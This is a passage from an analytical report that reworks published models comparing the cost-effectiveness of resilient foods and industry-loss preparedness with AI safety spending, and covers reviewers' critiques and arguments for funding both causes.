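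⅔ × 0.16 × 0.26 + ⅓ × 0.08 ≈ 0.054

The model then estimates what one more researcher achieves. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the total amount of work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each of the 500 extra researchers would therefore avert 0.006% on average. With logarithmic returns, the first of them would avert about 1.4 times that average.

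Hiring one person may also draw others into the field, and the model assumes that each hire eventually adds 2.3 researchers, including the original one. It leaves out the additional people's salaries, which makes AI safety look cheaper than it is. A researcher costs $6 million over a career, so a field of 500 costs $3 billion. The model therefore compares resilient foods with the next dollar spent on AI safety after the first $3 billion. If the spending forecasts for 2026 are right, the field may soon pass that point or may already have passed it.

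### Comparing the two with average inputs

A rough comparison, which the paper does not contain, is to put the mean inputs into the formulas from the first section. For nuclear war, the S model's numbers give

0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30 ÷ $80 million ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰

of humanity's long-term potential per dollar, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ after moral hazard. For AI safety, the sum is

0.054 × 0.03 ÷ 500 × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ $6 million ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹².

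AI safety costs almost $60 million per basis point, and resilient foods cost about $500,000. On these figures, a dollar spent on resilient foods does about 110 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety.

That counts only nuclear war. In the S model the 10% shortfalls contribute even more:

0.03 × 20 × 0.13 × 0.30 ÷ $80 million ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰

The two add up to 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 280 times the figure for AI safety. In the E model, war contributes 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the shortfalls about a hundredth of that.

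The S model's published ratio for the same comparison is much lower, at 20, because averaging a formula's results over a range of inputs can give a very different answer from using the average input, especially when the formula divides by that input. Suppose the AI safety field is equally likely to have 100 or 900 researchers. At the average of 500, one more researcher increases the field by 1/500. But one more increases the small field by 1/100 and the large one by 1/900, and the average of those is about 1/180. So the uncertainty alone makes an extra researcher look nearly three times as valuable.

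Dividing by its uncertain cost gives the food side a similar but smaller boost, so some of the difference cancels out. The rest probably comes from the AI side. A ratio of 20 implies a mean value for AI safety of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, and the E model's ratio of 10 implies 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. But the reported 95th percentile for AI safety is 1 × 10⁻¹¹, so more than 95% of the draws must lie below the mean, and a few very large ones must be raising it. A lognormal distribution, the skewed shape used for most inputs, would have a mean of only about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² with the same 5th and 95th percentiles.

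The size of the research community could explain this. The paper gives it a normal distribution (a bell curve) with 5th and 95th percentiles of 90 and 1,000. The paper states no lower limit for this input, and without one, about one draw in forty would be a negative number of researchers and about one in a thousand would fall between zero and five. Another researcher would appear 500 times as valuable in a field of one person as in a field of 500, so a single draw close enough to zero could distort the average. Finding out how much of the gap this explains would require rerunning the model.

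If this happened, it made AI safety look better than it should, and correcting it would raise the published ratios in favour of food. The correction would barely change the confidence figures below, which measure how often food wins by any margin.

### The published results

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | S model: times as good as AI safety | S model: confidence | E model: times as good as AI safety | E model: confidence |
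|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The confidence figure is the share of draws in which resilient foods beat AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues lead with it in the abstract of the peer-reviewed paper and consider it more reliable than the ratios, which a few extreme draws can change. The abstract of an earlier preprint gives slightly higher percentages.

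The three rows differ because the model assumes logarithmic returns. The authors estimated that people had spent under $1 million on resilient foods, mostly as volunteer time, so the next dollar was worth far more than the average dollar in a $100 million programme. That estimate is out of date because SFF and Coefficient Giving have both since funded such work. If $5 million of that funding counts, the next dollar is worth a fifth of what it was, and the ratios of 400 and 100 fall to about 80 and 20.

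The 98% confidence also depends on the model being sound. The authors say that uncertainty about the model and the underlying theory is very large and significantly reduces their overall confidence, but they don't quantify the reduction. They also assume that neither kind of work does net harm, reasoning that harm is possible in both fields and no more likely in one than the other.

### How much the inputs would have to change

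In the S model, three inputs had to be set to the pessimistic ends of their ranges before the next dollar did more good in AI safety than in resilient foods. The yearly chance of war had to fall to 0.0048%, the loss from a harvest shortfall to 0.005% of long-term potential, and the share of the war loss averted to 3%. With all three changes, the next dollar did 0.22 times as much good in resilient foods as in AI safety.

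The E model took five changes:

- a programme cost of $100 million
- a useful life of 30 years
- a 0.018% yearly chance of war
- a loss of 0.001% from a shortfall
- 10% of the war loss averted

That lowered the ratio to 0.44. The paper concludes that the case for funding resilient foods now is robust if one accepts the model's assumptions.

The test is less demanding than it sounds because it applies only to the next dollar, where food starts with an advantage of a factor of 100 or 400. For the 100 millionth dollar, the factor is only 4 or 6. The authors also did not vary the AI inputs. If doubling AI safety work would avert 10% of the bad outcomes, the top of the authors' range, and the field had 250 people instead of 500, another dollar for AI safety would do nearly seven times as much good as it does with average inputs. That would reverse the result for the 100 millionth dollar in both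 versions, but not for the next dollar.

A single belief can also change several inputs at once. Someone who thinks people would almost certainly recover from both kinds of disaster would lower the estimated loss from each. In the S model, the next dollar would do equal good in the two fields if a war destroyed about 0.1% of long-term potential and a shortfall about 0.03%. Bostrom might well accept numbers that low.

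The estimated value of resilient foods depended most on the yearly chance of nuclear war in the E model, and on the loss from a 10% harvest shortfall in the S model. The second input is also one of the most doubtful numbers in the paper. The survey gave two examples of such a shortfall: a regional nuclear war, and an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. People recovered from 1816, and there is no obvious sign that humanity lost a large part of its future because of it. The modern world might be more fragile, especially if hungry countries have nuclear weapons, but an average loss of 13% still seems very high.

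It also conflicts with the figures in the AI model. A 3% yearly chance of losing 13% of humanity's potential is an expected loss of about 0.4% a year, and nuclear war adds another 0.25%. At those rates, the two would destroy nearly half of humanity's potential over a century. But in the AI model, the total existential risk over the same century is 16%, which leaves only about 12% for everything other than AI. Existential risk excludes smaller permanent losses, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

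Reducing the S model's losses to fit within the 12% would cut the value of resilient foods to about a fifth. The next dollar would still do far more good if spent on resilient foods than on AI safety, but the 100 millionth dollar would do about the same good on either. The E model's losses already fit within the 12%, since its disasters destroy only about 3.5% of humanity's potential in a century.

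### The survey

The S model's most influential inputs come from a survey that the authors sent to 32 researchers, eight of whom replied. Four of the respondents had ties to ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. The authors acknowledge that people close to ALLFED may exaggerate both the damage from a nuclear war and the value of preparing for it. They also note that the survey's wording may have encouraged favourable answers. They asked how much a nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential and how much the food work would help, which assumes that the work would help at all.

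In each draw the computer picked one of the eight answers to a question at random, so the ends of the S model's ranges are the lowest and highest replies. One respondent thought a nuclear war would destroy about 1% of humanity's potential, and another thought about 90%. The average was 42%, but the answers differ so much that the choice among them could decide whether resilient foods or AI safety comes out ahead.

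The earlier version of the analysis shows how unstable such averages can be. In 2018 Denkenberger reported seven replies from 31 researchers, including his own, with much lower means:

| Average answer | 2018 version | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Potential lost in a nuclear war | 17% | 42% |
| Potential lost in a 10% shortfall | 5% | 13% |
| War loss averted by about $100 million | 17% | 30% |
| Shortfall loss averted by about $100 million | 25% | 30% |

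One extra reply cannot account for the change, because an eighth person would have had to answer more than 200% to raise the average war loss from 17% to 42%. Either some respondents or answers were different, or the authors calculated the means differently. With the 2018 averages and the S model's other inputs, a dollar for resilient foods would do less than a third as much good. The 100 millionth dollar would then do less than twice as much good as a dollar for AI safety, instead of six times as much.

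The E model, which uses Sandberg's inputs, also favours food, but it offers less independent support than it might seem to, because the two versions reach similar totals for different reasons. Sandberg expected a war to do much less lasting damage, but this was offset by assuming a programme that costs half as much and stays useful almost four times as long. If the E model used the S model's cost and useful life, the estimated value of food would be about 7.5 times lower. The 100 millionth dollar would then do more good in AI safety, although the next dollar would still do about 13 times as much good in resilient foods. Both versions support spending the first few million dollars on resilient foods much more firmly than spending the full $100 million.

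### The 2023 evaluations

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes expert reviews of research without running a journal of its own, chose this paper for its first evaluation. It recruited three reviewers and published their names. Alex Bates is a cost-effectiveness analyst, Anca Hanea is a probability researcher at the University of Melbourne, and Scott Janzwood is a political scientist who studies decisions under uncertainty. Taylor (2023), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarised their ratings, which are out of 100:

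| Evaluator | Overall | Methods | Relevance to global priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Hanea | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Janzwood | 65 | not rated | 80 |

Janzwood said he was not qualified to judge the methods, and disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had served on his doctoral committee. Hanea's field is modelling under uncertainty, but she had never worked on catastrophic risk. Bates had spent ten years on cost-effectiveness analysis, so his low rating deserves particular weight there. All three thought the paper's question was very important.

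Bates's most serious objection was that the authors compared resilient foods only with AI safety, when they should have compared each with doing nothing beyond what people already do. A mediocre food programme can look excellent next to a bad estimate for AI safety, and even a harmful one could rank higher if the alternative were worse. Doing nothing more might also be better than the authors assume, because companies could develop some of these foods for profit.

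Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the paper does give the value of food per dollar in absolute terms. They also offered an outside yardstick, an estimate that Open Philanthropy's last dollar removes 0.05 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion. They put their own median for food at 500 basis points per $1 billion, or about 10,000 times as much. (They also wrote it as 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, which would be 2,000 basis points, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

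The yardstick helps with one of Bates's worries, that resilient foods come out ahead because the paper's estimate for AI safety is unfairly low. It values a dollar at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of humanity's potential, which is below even the 5th percentile of the paper's range for AI safety. By that standard, the paper's estimate of AI safety is generous.

The reply does not show that the food estimate is right. With mean inputs, the S model implies that an $80 million programme would save almost 4% of humanity's long-term potential, compared with doing nothing. Sandberg's inputs give about 0.5% for $40 million. A donor who finds those numbers too good to be true should also distrust the ratios. The reply also does not answer Bates's point about companies, although the paper argues that they have other priorities.

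Bates also objected to calling the E model an expert model. He saw it as another survey with a single respondent, Sandberg, who was also an author and had no obvious expertise in agricultural research. He suspected that Sandberg had seen the S model's results before choosing his inputs. The authors said they had not shown Sandberg the S model's inputs, but accepted that in such a small field everyone may have started from the same few influential estimates. The large differences between the two sets of inputs make copying unlikely, but they don't address the complaint that one person supplied every number.

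Bates argued that the authors made their conclusion look more robust than it was by never moving an input beyond its stated range. For example, the yearly chance of nuclear war could be lower than 0.0048%, in which case fewer of the other inputs would have to change to overturn the conclusion. He suspected that the authors had swapped the S and E values for this input by mistake. They replied that the figures were correct, and that 0.0048% was the 5th percentile of the S model's estimate after another 49 years without a nuclear war. Their reply resolves the suspected error but does not show that the range is wide enough. Bates had similar doubts about the logarithmic returns, the zero discount rate and the low cost of the programme, and Hanea questioned whether the food and AI risks were independent.

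Hanea asked how the authors knew they had chosen a good structure, since they had tested no others. They answered that an earlier version counted only one route to lasting harm, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and that the newer one includes more. Adding routes makes the model more complete, but it also replaces a chain of separate questions, such as whether civilisation would collapse and whether people would rebuild, with one broad guess about the share of the future lost. That guess is harder for outsiders to check and may also be harder for respondents to make.

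Janzwood was less troubled by the authors' stake in the result. He thought it normal for the people who know a subject best to argue for funding it, and felt the authors had disclosed enough. He would have liked more discussion of uncertainties that research could settle, such as how resilient foods would affect people's health and resistance to disease. He thought society would ideally fund both fields properly.

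Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper alone. The authors say they never intended that. He suggested repeating the survey with a broader panel. Recalculating the results without the answers from ALLFED's affiliates and the authors would be an easier check, but it would leave at most four respondents.

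## The case for preparing for a loss of electricity and industry

A year before their paper on resilient foods, Denkenberger and colleagues published a similar comparison between AI safety and preparing for a loss of industry. In both versions of their model, the first dollars spent on this preparation are more cost-effective than money spent on AI safety, but the two estimates of the whole programme's value differ by a factor of about 500.

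### How industry could stop

Solar storms have destroyed transformers connected to long transmission lines. In 1859 a large storm, the Carrington event, damaged telegraph lines, the only electrical infrastructure of the time. A storm of that size narrowly missed the Earth in 2012. If one hit now, it could cut off power at high latitudes, which might stop about a tenth of the world's industry. Two storms in the past 2,000 years appear to have been much stronger, and another that strong might stop industry worldwide.

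A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that could disable electricity over part of a continent. One or two weapons might disable a whole country's electricity, so a state could use them against a much stronger enemy.

Attackers can also use ordinary weapons. In 2013 a sniper disabled 17 transformers at a California substation that supplied Silicon Valley. Repairs took about a month and cost roughly $100 million, including improvements. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take months or years, so a coordinated attack with guns could black out a region for a long time. Hackers can attack from another continent, and there is evidence that a computer virus caused a power cut in Ukraine.

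A pandemic would disable the grid more slowly. Illness, fear, quarantine and death would keep grid workers at home, and small blackouts would spread over several weeks because nobody could repair storm damage quickly. Electricity supply and demand would fall out of balance, power stations would shut down automatically to prevent damage, and too few staff would be available to restart them. The large blackout that followed would stop phones, the internet, water utilities and the extraction of oil and gas. Without fuel and communications, nobody could deliver the spare parts to repair the grid.

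The effects of losing electricity and industry are much the same whatever the cause. City taps run dry, trucks and tractors run out of fuel, and farms lose their supply of factory-made fertiliser. Stored food would probably run out before industry was restored. Denkenberger and colleagues think farming without industry could still grow enough to feed everyone, at about 1.3 dry tons per hectare per year, but much of that food would be far from the people who needed it. Hungry people would leave the cities, and society could split into smaller and smaller groups. The researchers think this is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they worry that cities and large-scale cooperation might never return.

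### What the money would buy

Protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and the authors estimate about $100 billion for the world, not counting protection against hackers. They would prefer this to a backup plan, but doubt that governments will pay for it soon. The programme they propose is meant to keep people alive while the power is off, and costs less than a thousandth as much.

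About $5 million would go to a shortwave radio network. Ten large stations with backup power could communicate across oceans, and 4,000 smaller receivers, each connected to a laptop and printer, could print instructions. About 80% of the world's population would live within 40 km of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without motor vehicles. The equipment would stay disconnected from the grid so that a pulse could not destroy it. There may already be 1.5 million amateur shortwave stations, but the plan excludes them because nobody knows how many are unplugged and have backup power.

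The printed instructions would explain how to:

- treat water with bleach, sunlight or boiling
- convert a car so that horses or cattle can pull it
- make wood-burning stoves and hand farming tools from scrap
- fertilise fields with wood ash and plant more beans and peas
- clear forest without power saws, by cutting a ring of bark from each tree and burning it once it has dried

Part of the money would pay for tests on people with no training, since many of these ideas exist only on paper.

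The third expense is planning, which might cost $1 million to $30 million. Governments would have to work out where city dwellers should go and get the receiving areas to agree in advance. In a pandemic, officials could also warn people to store water before the power failed. The best first step would be much cheaper and would involve collecting designs for hand tools and animal-drawn tools and giving them to a few governments and to owners of disconnected radios.

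### The two models

As in the food paper, one version (model 1) uses a survey for some inputs and the other (model 2) uses Sandberg's estimates. The table gives each input's mean and, where there is one, its range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 (Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $30 million (10–70) | $50 million (5–150) |
| Years it stays useful | 25 (10–50) | 20 (5–50) |
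| Yearly chance of global loss of industry | 0.3% (0.01–1%) | 0.09% (0.05–0.15%) |
| Yearly chance of a 10% loss | 3% (0.1–10%) | 0.4% (0.1–1%) |
| Long-term potential lost, global | 16% (poll) | 7% (5–10%) |
| Long-term potential lost, 10% loss | 13% (0.03–40%) | 0.03% (0.001–0.1%) |
| Share of the global loss averted | 40% (poll) | 3% (1–5%) |
| Share of the 10% loss averted | 12% (3–30%) | 5% (2–10%) |

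The paper's text gives Sandberg's figure for the potential lost in a 10% disruption as 0.4%, but that is above the top of his range. This report uses 0.03%, which follows from the range and fits the published results.

The poll took place at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. The audience heard a presentation and then estimated how much of humanity's potential a global loss of industry would destroy, with current preparation and after about $30 million of extra work. People who have just heard a talk about a problem may well overrate it. Respondents also had to choose among broad bands, the highest being 10% to 100%. Half chose that band, and the authors recorded each of those answers as 30%, so they account for 15 of the 16 percentage points in the average. If the authors had used the middle of the band, 55%, the average would have been about 28%.

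The yearly chances are largely guesses. One estimate for a storm like the Carrington event is 0.033% a year, while another study implies more than 1%. A third source gives 0.1% for a storm twenty times as powerful, which conflicts with the first estimate because a stronger storm should be rarer. The authors knew of no numerical estimates for a coordinated cyberattack or an industry-stopping pandemic. Sandberg's 0.09% for a global loss from any cause is close to the 0.1% for the giant storm alone, so it implies very little added risk from attacks or disease.

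### The results

The AI side uses the same submodel as the food paper and again values a dollar spent after the first $3 billion.

| Dollar spent on loss of industry | Model 1: times as good as AI safety | Model 1: confidence | Model 2: times as good as AI safety | Model 2: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
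| The last dollar | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

The range of 50% to 88% often cited with this paper is for the last dollar. The paper's conclusion and Denkenberger and colleagues' summary on ALLFED's website both apply it to the whole sum, but the results for the whole sum are 76% and 95%. All these figures depend on the models being correct. A reader of the online draft objected to a sentence that stated 99% to 100% confidence as fact, and the published version attributes that confidence to the models.

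Under Sandberg's inputs, the average dollar spent on preparedness has a mean cost-effectiveness one-fifth that of AI safety, yet it is more cost-effective in 76% of the draws. The paper attributes this to the wider spread of the AI estimates, since a few extreme draws can raise their mean, as in the food paper. There the distortion did not change which option came out ahead, but here it might. The ratio of 0.2 implies a mean for AI safety of about 1 × 10⁻¹¹ of long-term potential per dollar, twice the published 95th percentile. If the AI estimates followed a lognormal distribution with the published 5th and 95th percentiles, the ratio would be about 1.6, so even with Sandberg's numbers the preparedness programme as a whole would be more cost-effective than AI safety, though the last dollar spent on it would still be less so.

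The next dollar does so well largely because the paper counts less than $100,000 of past spending. Under logarithmic returns, Sandberg's mean ratio of 20 would fall to 1 once total spending reached $2 million. Model 1's ratio would not fall to 1 until spending reached $500 million, far more than the programme needs. The paper acknowledges that others have spent perhaps tens of millions on organic farming and on designs for equipment people can build from scratch. It includes this spending only when estimating the value of later dollars, on the grounds that nobody has yet taken the cheapest first steps. If even $2 million of it counted from the start, the next dollar would have no advantage under Sandberg's mean ratio.

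The authors again tested where the next dollar would do more good by moving inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. AI safety came out ahead only after seven changes in model 1 and four in model 2. One of the four is hard to interpret because the results table lists a programme cost of $5 million as pessimistic, but that is the low end of Sandberg's range. It may be a misprint for $150 million.

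### Comparison with food

The case for this programme is weaker than the case for resilient foods only in Sandberg's version. His inputs for a global loss of industry and for a nuclear war compare as follows:

| Sandberg's input | Nuclear war and resilient foods | Global loss of industry | Advantage to food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.5% | 0.09% | 5.6 times |
| Years the work stays useful | 75 | 20 | 3.8 times |
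| Long-term potential lost | 7% | 7% | none |
| Share of the loss averted | 20% | 3% | 6.7 times |
| Cost | $40 million | $50 million | 1.25 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make an average dollar about 170 times as valuable when spent on resilient foods. The biggest difference is in the share of the loss averted. After a nuclear war, much of the world would still have working factories and telephones, and governments could look up how to make sugar from wood. Several electromagnetic pulses could disable the internet at once, and Sandberg doubted that advice would reach the people who needed it. The 20-year figure comes from a cautious estimate of how long radio equipment lasts. The 75-year figure for food seemed too long in the previous section. If both programmes lasted 20 years, food's advantage would fall to about 46 times.

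In model 1, loss of industry comes out slightly ahead of food on average inputs:

0.003 × 25 × 0.16 × 0.40 ÷ $30 million ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

for a global loss, and

0.03 × 25 × 0.13 × 0.12 ÷ $30 million ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰

for the 10% disruptions. The total, 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's potential per dollar, compares with 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the S model for food. The published ratios differ much more, 100 against 20, so most of that difference must come from a lower average value for AI safety.

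About 70% of the total depends on the 10% disruptions. The conference poll did not ask about these, so the authors used the 13% loss from their survey about a 10% fall in world harvests. That figure was already one of the most doubtful inputs in the food paper, and it fits even less well here. As the authors point out, if rich countries lost their industry they would have to feed less grain to animals, which could free about as much food as the world had lost. Model 1 was more sensitive to this input than to any other. Together with the global losses, it implies that humanity would lose over a third of its potential in a century from failures of industry alone, whereas total existential risk in the AI submodel is 16% over the same period. Even without the 10% disruptions, though, model 1 would favour the programme over AI safety by a wide margin.

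A reader of the draft suspected that survivors of such a collapse would be better at avoiding the next disaster, not worse, because the trauma would make people take catastrophic risks more seriously. Tieman, a co-author, replied that small groups struggling for food and shelter could hardly coordinate across the world, and that harsh conditions might favour stable but repressive societies that prevented rebuilding. This is possible, but Tieman gave no reason in the reply to think it would happen 7% of the time, let alone 16%.

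### Pandemics and missing workers

The newer evidence mostly concerns pandemics as a cause of such a loss. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025), a study by ALLFED with the Oxford Biosecurity Group, examines what would happen if a virus spread as easily as measles and killed a far larger share of the people it infected than COVID-19 did. Disposable masks would not protect indoor workers well enough against such a virus, so the researchers estimated how many better respirators the United States could find in the first three months, and how many it would need for essential workers who cannot work from home.

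The results appear in *Protecting against vital worker shortages*, ALLFED's summary of the study:

| Reusable or powered respirators in the United States | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by vital workers | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| In national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| In stockpiles, shops, factories and private workplaces | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |

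Even a perfect effort to collect them would meet only about a fifth of the need. The team also interviewed eight people from the food, water, energy, telecommunications and protective equipment sectors. Power station control rooms were a particular weakness because operators work close together and are hard to replace. One infection can put a whole shift in quarantine, and without good planning an energy company could reportedly run out of operators within weeks. If water or power then failed, infections would rise and even fewer people would come to work.

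Some evidence suggests that fear alone can cut production. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts, largely because farm workers were afraid of infection. But a 12% fall is far from a collapse, and Mulhall and colleagues acknowledge that industries managed the staff shortages of COVID-19. Governments could also send soldiers to fill some of the gaps, as the 2021 paper notes.

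The study recommends plans that cost little until a crisis comes, such as redistributing respirators from less important workplaces, improving ventilation and housing key staff on site. Some energy companies housed workers this way during COVID-19. A similar lockdown at an iPhone factory in China with 200,000 employees led to protests, so ALLFED suggests attracting volunteers with good housing and high pay. ALLFED is also trying to influence how countries apply a European Union directive that requires risk assessments for critical infrastructure every four years, but it is unclear whether these will cover extreme pandemics. For digital attacks, *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats* (2024) also recommends assigning roles and building skills in advance. This preparation would matter more if AI made such attacks easier.

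The most important change to the 2021 model is probably in the share of the loss averted. Sandberg's 3% reflects disasters that destroy communications without warning. A pandemic would leave phones and the internet working for weeks, so plans could reach the people who need them. The shortage of respirators also makes an extreme pandemic more likely to stop industry, but the study does not estimate how often such a pandemic would occur. Neither paper gives a reason to change the estimates for solar storms or electromagnetic pulses.

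Sandberg's result could change a great deal with one more number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pandemic has a 0.1% yearly chance of stopping industry worldwide, and that the programme would avert 20% of the loss, as he assumed for food after a nuclear war. With his other inputs unchanged, this would add

0.001 × 20 × 0.07 × 0.20 ÷ $50 million = 5.6 × 10⁻¹²

to a programme worth about 0.8 × 10⁻¹² per dollar on his average inputs. The programme would become roughly eight times as valuable, and its published ratio to AI safety would rise from 0.2 to about 1.7. At a yearly chance of 0.01%, the ratio would still be only about 0.35.

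## The case for funding both

In the models in the last two sections, AI safety and preparedness compete for the next dollar. Some researchers and funders argue for supporting both on grounds that do not depend on the models' ratios. They argue that civilisation needs several lines of defence, that donors cannot know which view of the risks is right, and that AI may itself cause the blackouts and famines that food and infrastructure plans address.

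### Several lines of defence

A disaster has to get past three layers of defence before it can kill everyone, according to Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention keeps it from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience lets some people survive the global catastrophe and rebuild, and emergency food belongs mainly to this layer. If c is the chance that the disaster starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that it then ends in extinction, the total risk is

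p = c × g × e

Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 2%, so that p is 0.2%. Cutting e from 2% to 1% would halve p, and so would cutting c from 20% to 10%, even though the cut in c is ten times as large in percentage points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to compare how many times they could halve each number, rather than how many percentage points they could remove.

The same multiplication works for other permanent losses. Someone who is as sure as Bostrom that people would rebuild after a nuclear war will put e very low, which reduces the long-term value of food plans and of preventing the war by the same factor. That confidence is a reason to prefer AI safety to both, but not a reason to prefer preventing the war to preparing for it. Since prevention already gets billions of dollars a year, halving e may well be cheaper than halving c.

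The formula can also support equal budgets for the three layers. As an invented example, suppose funders have $90 million for one risk, and the disaster is certain to get past any layer that receives $5 million or less. Each doubling of a layer's budget above that halves the chance, to 50% at $10 million and 25% at $20 million.

| Prevention | Response | Resilience | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
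| $30 million | $30 million | $30 million | 0.5% |
| $60 million | $20 million | $10 million | 1.0% |
| $45 million | $45 million | nothing | 1.2% |
| $70 million | $10 million | $10 million | 1.8% |

The equal split does best because an extra dollar is a larger proportional increase in a small budget than in a large one. But equal shares are best only if money affects all three layers in the same way. If doubling the resilience budget cut e by 16% instead of half, the best split would be $40 million, $40 million and $10 million. The result also depends on diminishing returns. If every extra $10 million halved the chance at the layer that received it, all splits would be equally good.

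Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that when the budget is large enough, every layer of defence with a decent chance of stopping the disaster should get some of it, though not necessarily an equal share. They would leave out a layer that money can hardly improve. For example, a large asteroid does global damage at once, so they see little point in funding a response and would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food production.

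Their argument for layered defence is about how to divide money within one risk, and they say explicitly that it does not cover how to divide money between risks. Halving a 10% risk from AI would remove five percentage points, while halving the 0.2% risk above would remove 0.1. A donor still has to ask what each halving would cost, which the models in the last two sections are meant to estimate. Layered defence is a good reason to spend part of a nuclear war budget on food, but it is not a reason to take that money from AI safety.

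Resilience may be the layer to leave out of the AI budget. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class an AI system that deliberately kills people as an "agency risk", meaning that something is trying to reach everybody. Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI could look for survivors, learn where they had stored food and plan around it. If e were already 95% and money could barely lower it, nearly all the AI budget should go to preventing such a system or stopping it early. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that permanently staffed, self-sufficient underground refuges might help even then, but these are very different from ALLFED's plans for seaweed and wood sugar.

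The simple formula leaves out a connection between risks. One catastrophe can weaken the defences against the next, and two in quick succession might cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a smaller example, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted flights to that airport, and the congestion had disrupted the usual taxiing routes. Conversely, *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when it faces a threat of extinction.

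If a nuclear war would make countries less able to cooperate on AI, food plans that kept governments working would also reduce the risk from AI. But a war might also destroy chip factories and delay AGI, which would leave more time for safety work. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so the effect on AI risk is at most an uncertain additional reason to fund preparedness.

### Not knowing which view is right

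Some large funders divide their money because they doubt their own beliefs. Karnofsky (2016) explained this policy in *Worldview Diversification*, describing the approach of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he co-founded. Many of its choices depended on questions it could not settle, such as how much chickens matter compared with people. It therefore wanted to support several "worldviews", or sets of debatable beliefs that each favour a particular kind of giving.

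Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, so it was willing to risk achieving nothing for a large enough chance of doing a great deal of good. A donor who fails to do any good suffers no special penalty like the bankruptcy of a company that loses everything. Karnofsky's reason for diversifying therefore differed from that of investors, who do it to make their returns less variable.

His main argument was that dividing the money can do the most good in expectation. It requires diminishing returns as well as uncertainty, as an invented example shows. Suppose a donor is 80% confident that the AI-first view is right. If it is, doubling the spending on AI safety is worth 10 units of good and doubling the spending on preparedness is worth 1. If it is wrong, the values are reversed. On average,

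AI safety: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2

preparedness: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8

With logarithmic returns, the best way to split all the money in the two fields is in proportion to these averages, or about 75% to AI safety and 25% to preparedness. If a dollar instead did the same good no matter how much people had already spent, and the two averages were values per dollar, the donor should give everything to AI safety, even though she is just as uncertain as before.

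Open Philanthropy gave two other reasons. One was that people with different fundamental values, before knowing which of them would end up with a fortune, would probably agree that whoever did should give something to the others' causes. This argument does not carry over easily to AI safety and preparedness, because it explicitly assumes differences in values that more information would not resolve. Two donors who disagree about when AGI will arrive, or how often nuclear wars happen, may have identical values, and at least one of them is mistaken.

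The remaining reason to fund both is that a funder with staff in many fields can change direction when its best guess changes. This applies more to preparedness, because small fields can lose experienced people quickly. ALLFED halved its team in 2025 and then sought $400,000 for a year. That is 0.04% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving will grant for AI safety in 2026, according to one forecast. Even a funder that strongly doubts the case for resilient foods might pay the $400,000 to keep experienced people available.

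*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) turned the policy into a rough procedure. The funder would divide its capital into "buckets", one for each worldview. The size of each bucket would depend on how plausible the worldview was, how much value would be at stake if it were true, and any fairness agreements between worldviews.

These worldviews differ about whose welfare counts, how much animals matter, and how to weigh present against future lives. None of these questions clearly separates AI safety from preparedness. A donor who cares mostly about future generations could put both in the same bucket and give all of its money to AI safety. So Coefficient Giving can follow the policy without spending anything on food for a nuclear winter. It could also consider preparedness in a bucket for people alive today, if the work would save enough of them. The funder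 still publishes the 2016 essay, with a note that some content may be outdated.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built online tools for donors who want to try different ways of dividing a budget. In its Moral Parliament tool, the user gives seats to delegates who represent different moral views, then chooses a rule for dividing the money among projects. In its portfolio tool, the user instead enters her attitude to risk and how quickly she expects returns to diminish. The choice of rule can matter as much as the beliefs. If eight delegates in ten favour AI safety and the other two favour preparedness, preparedness gets 20% of the money when each delegate controls an equal share, but nothing when the most popular view decides everything. These tools can show a donor what her assumptions imply, but she still has to supply the chance of war and the effect of a grant.

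### Whether a small donor should split her gift

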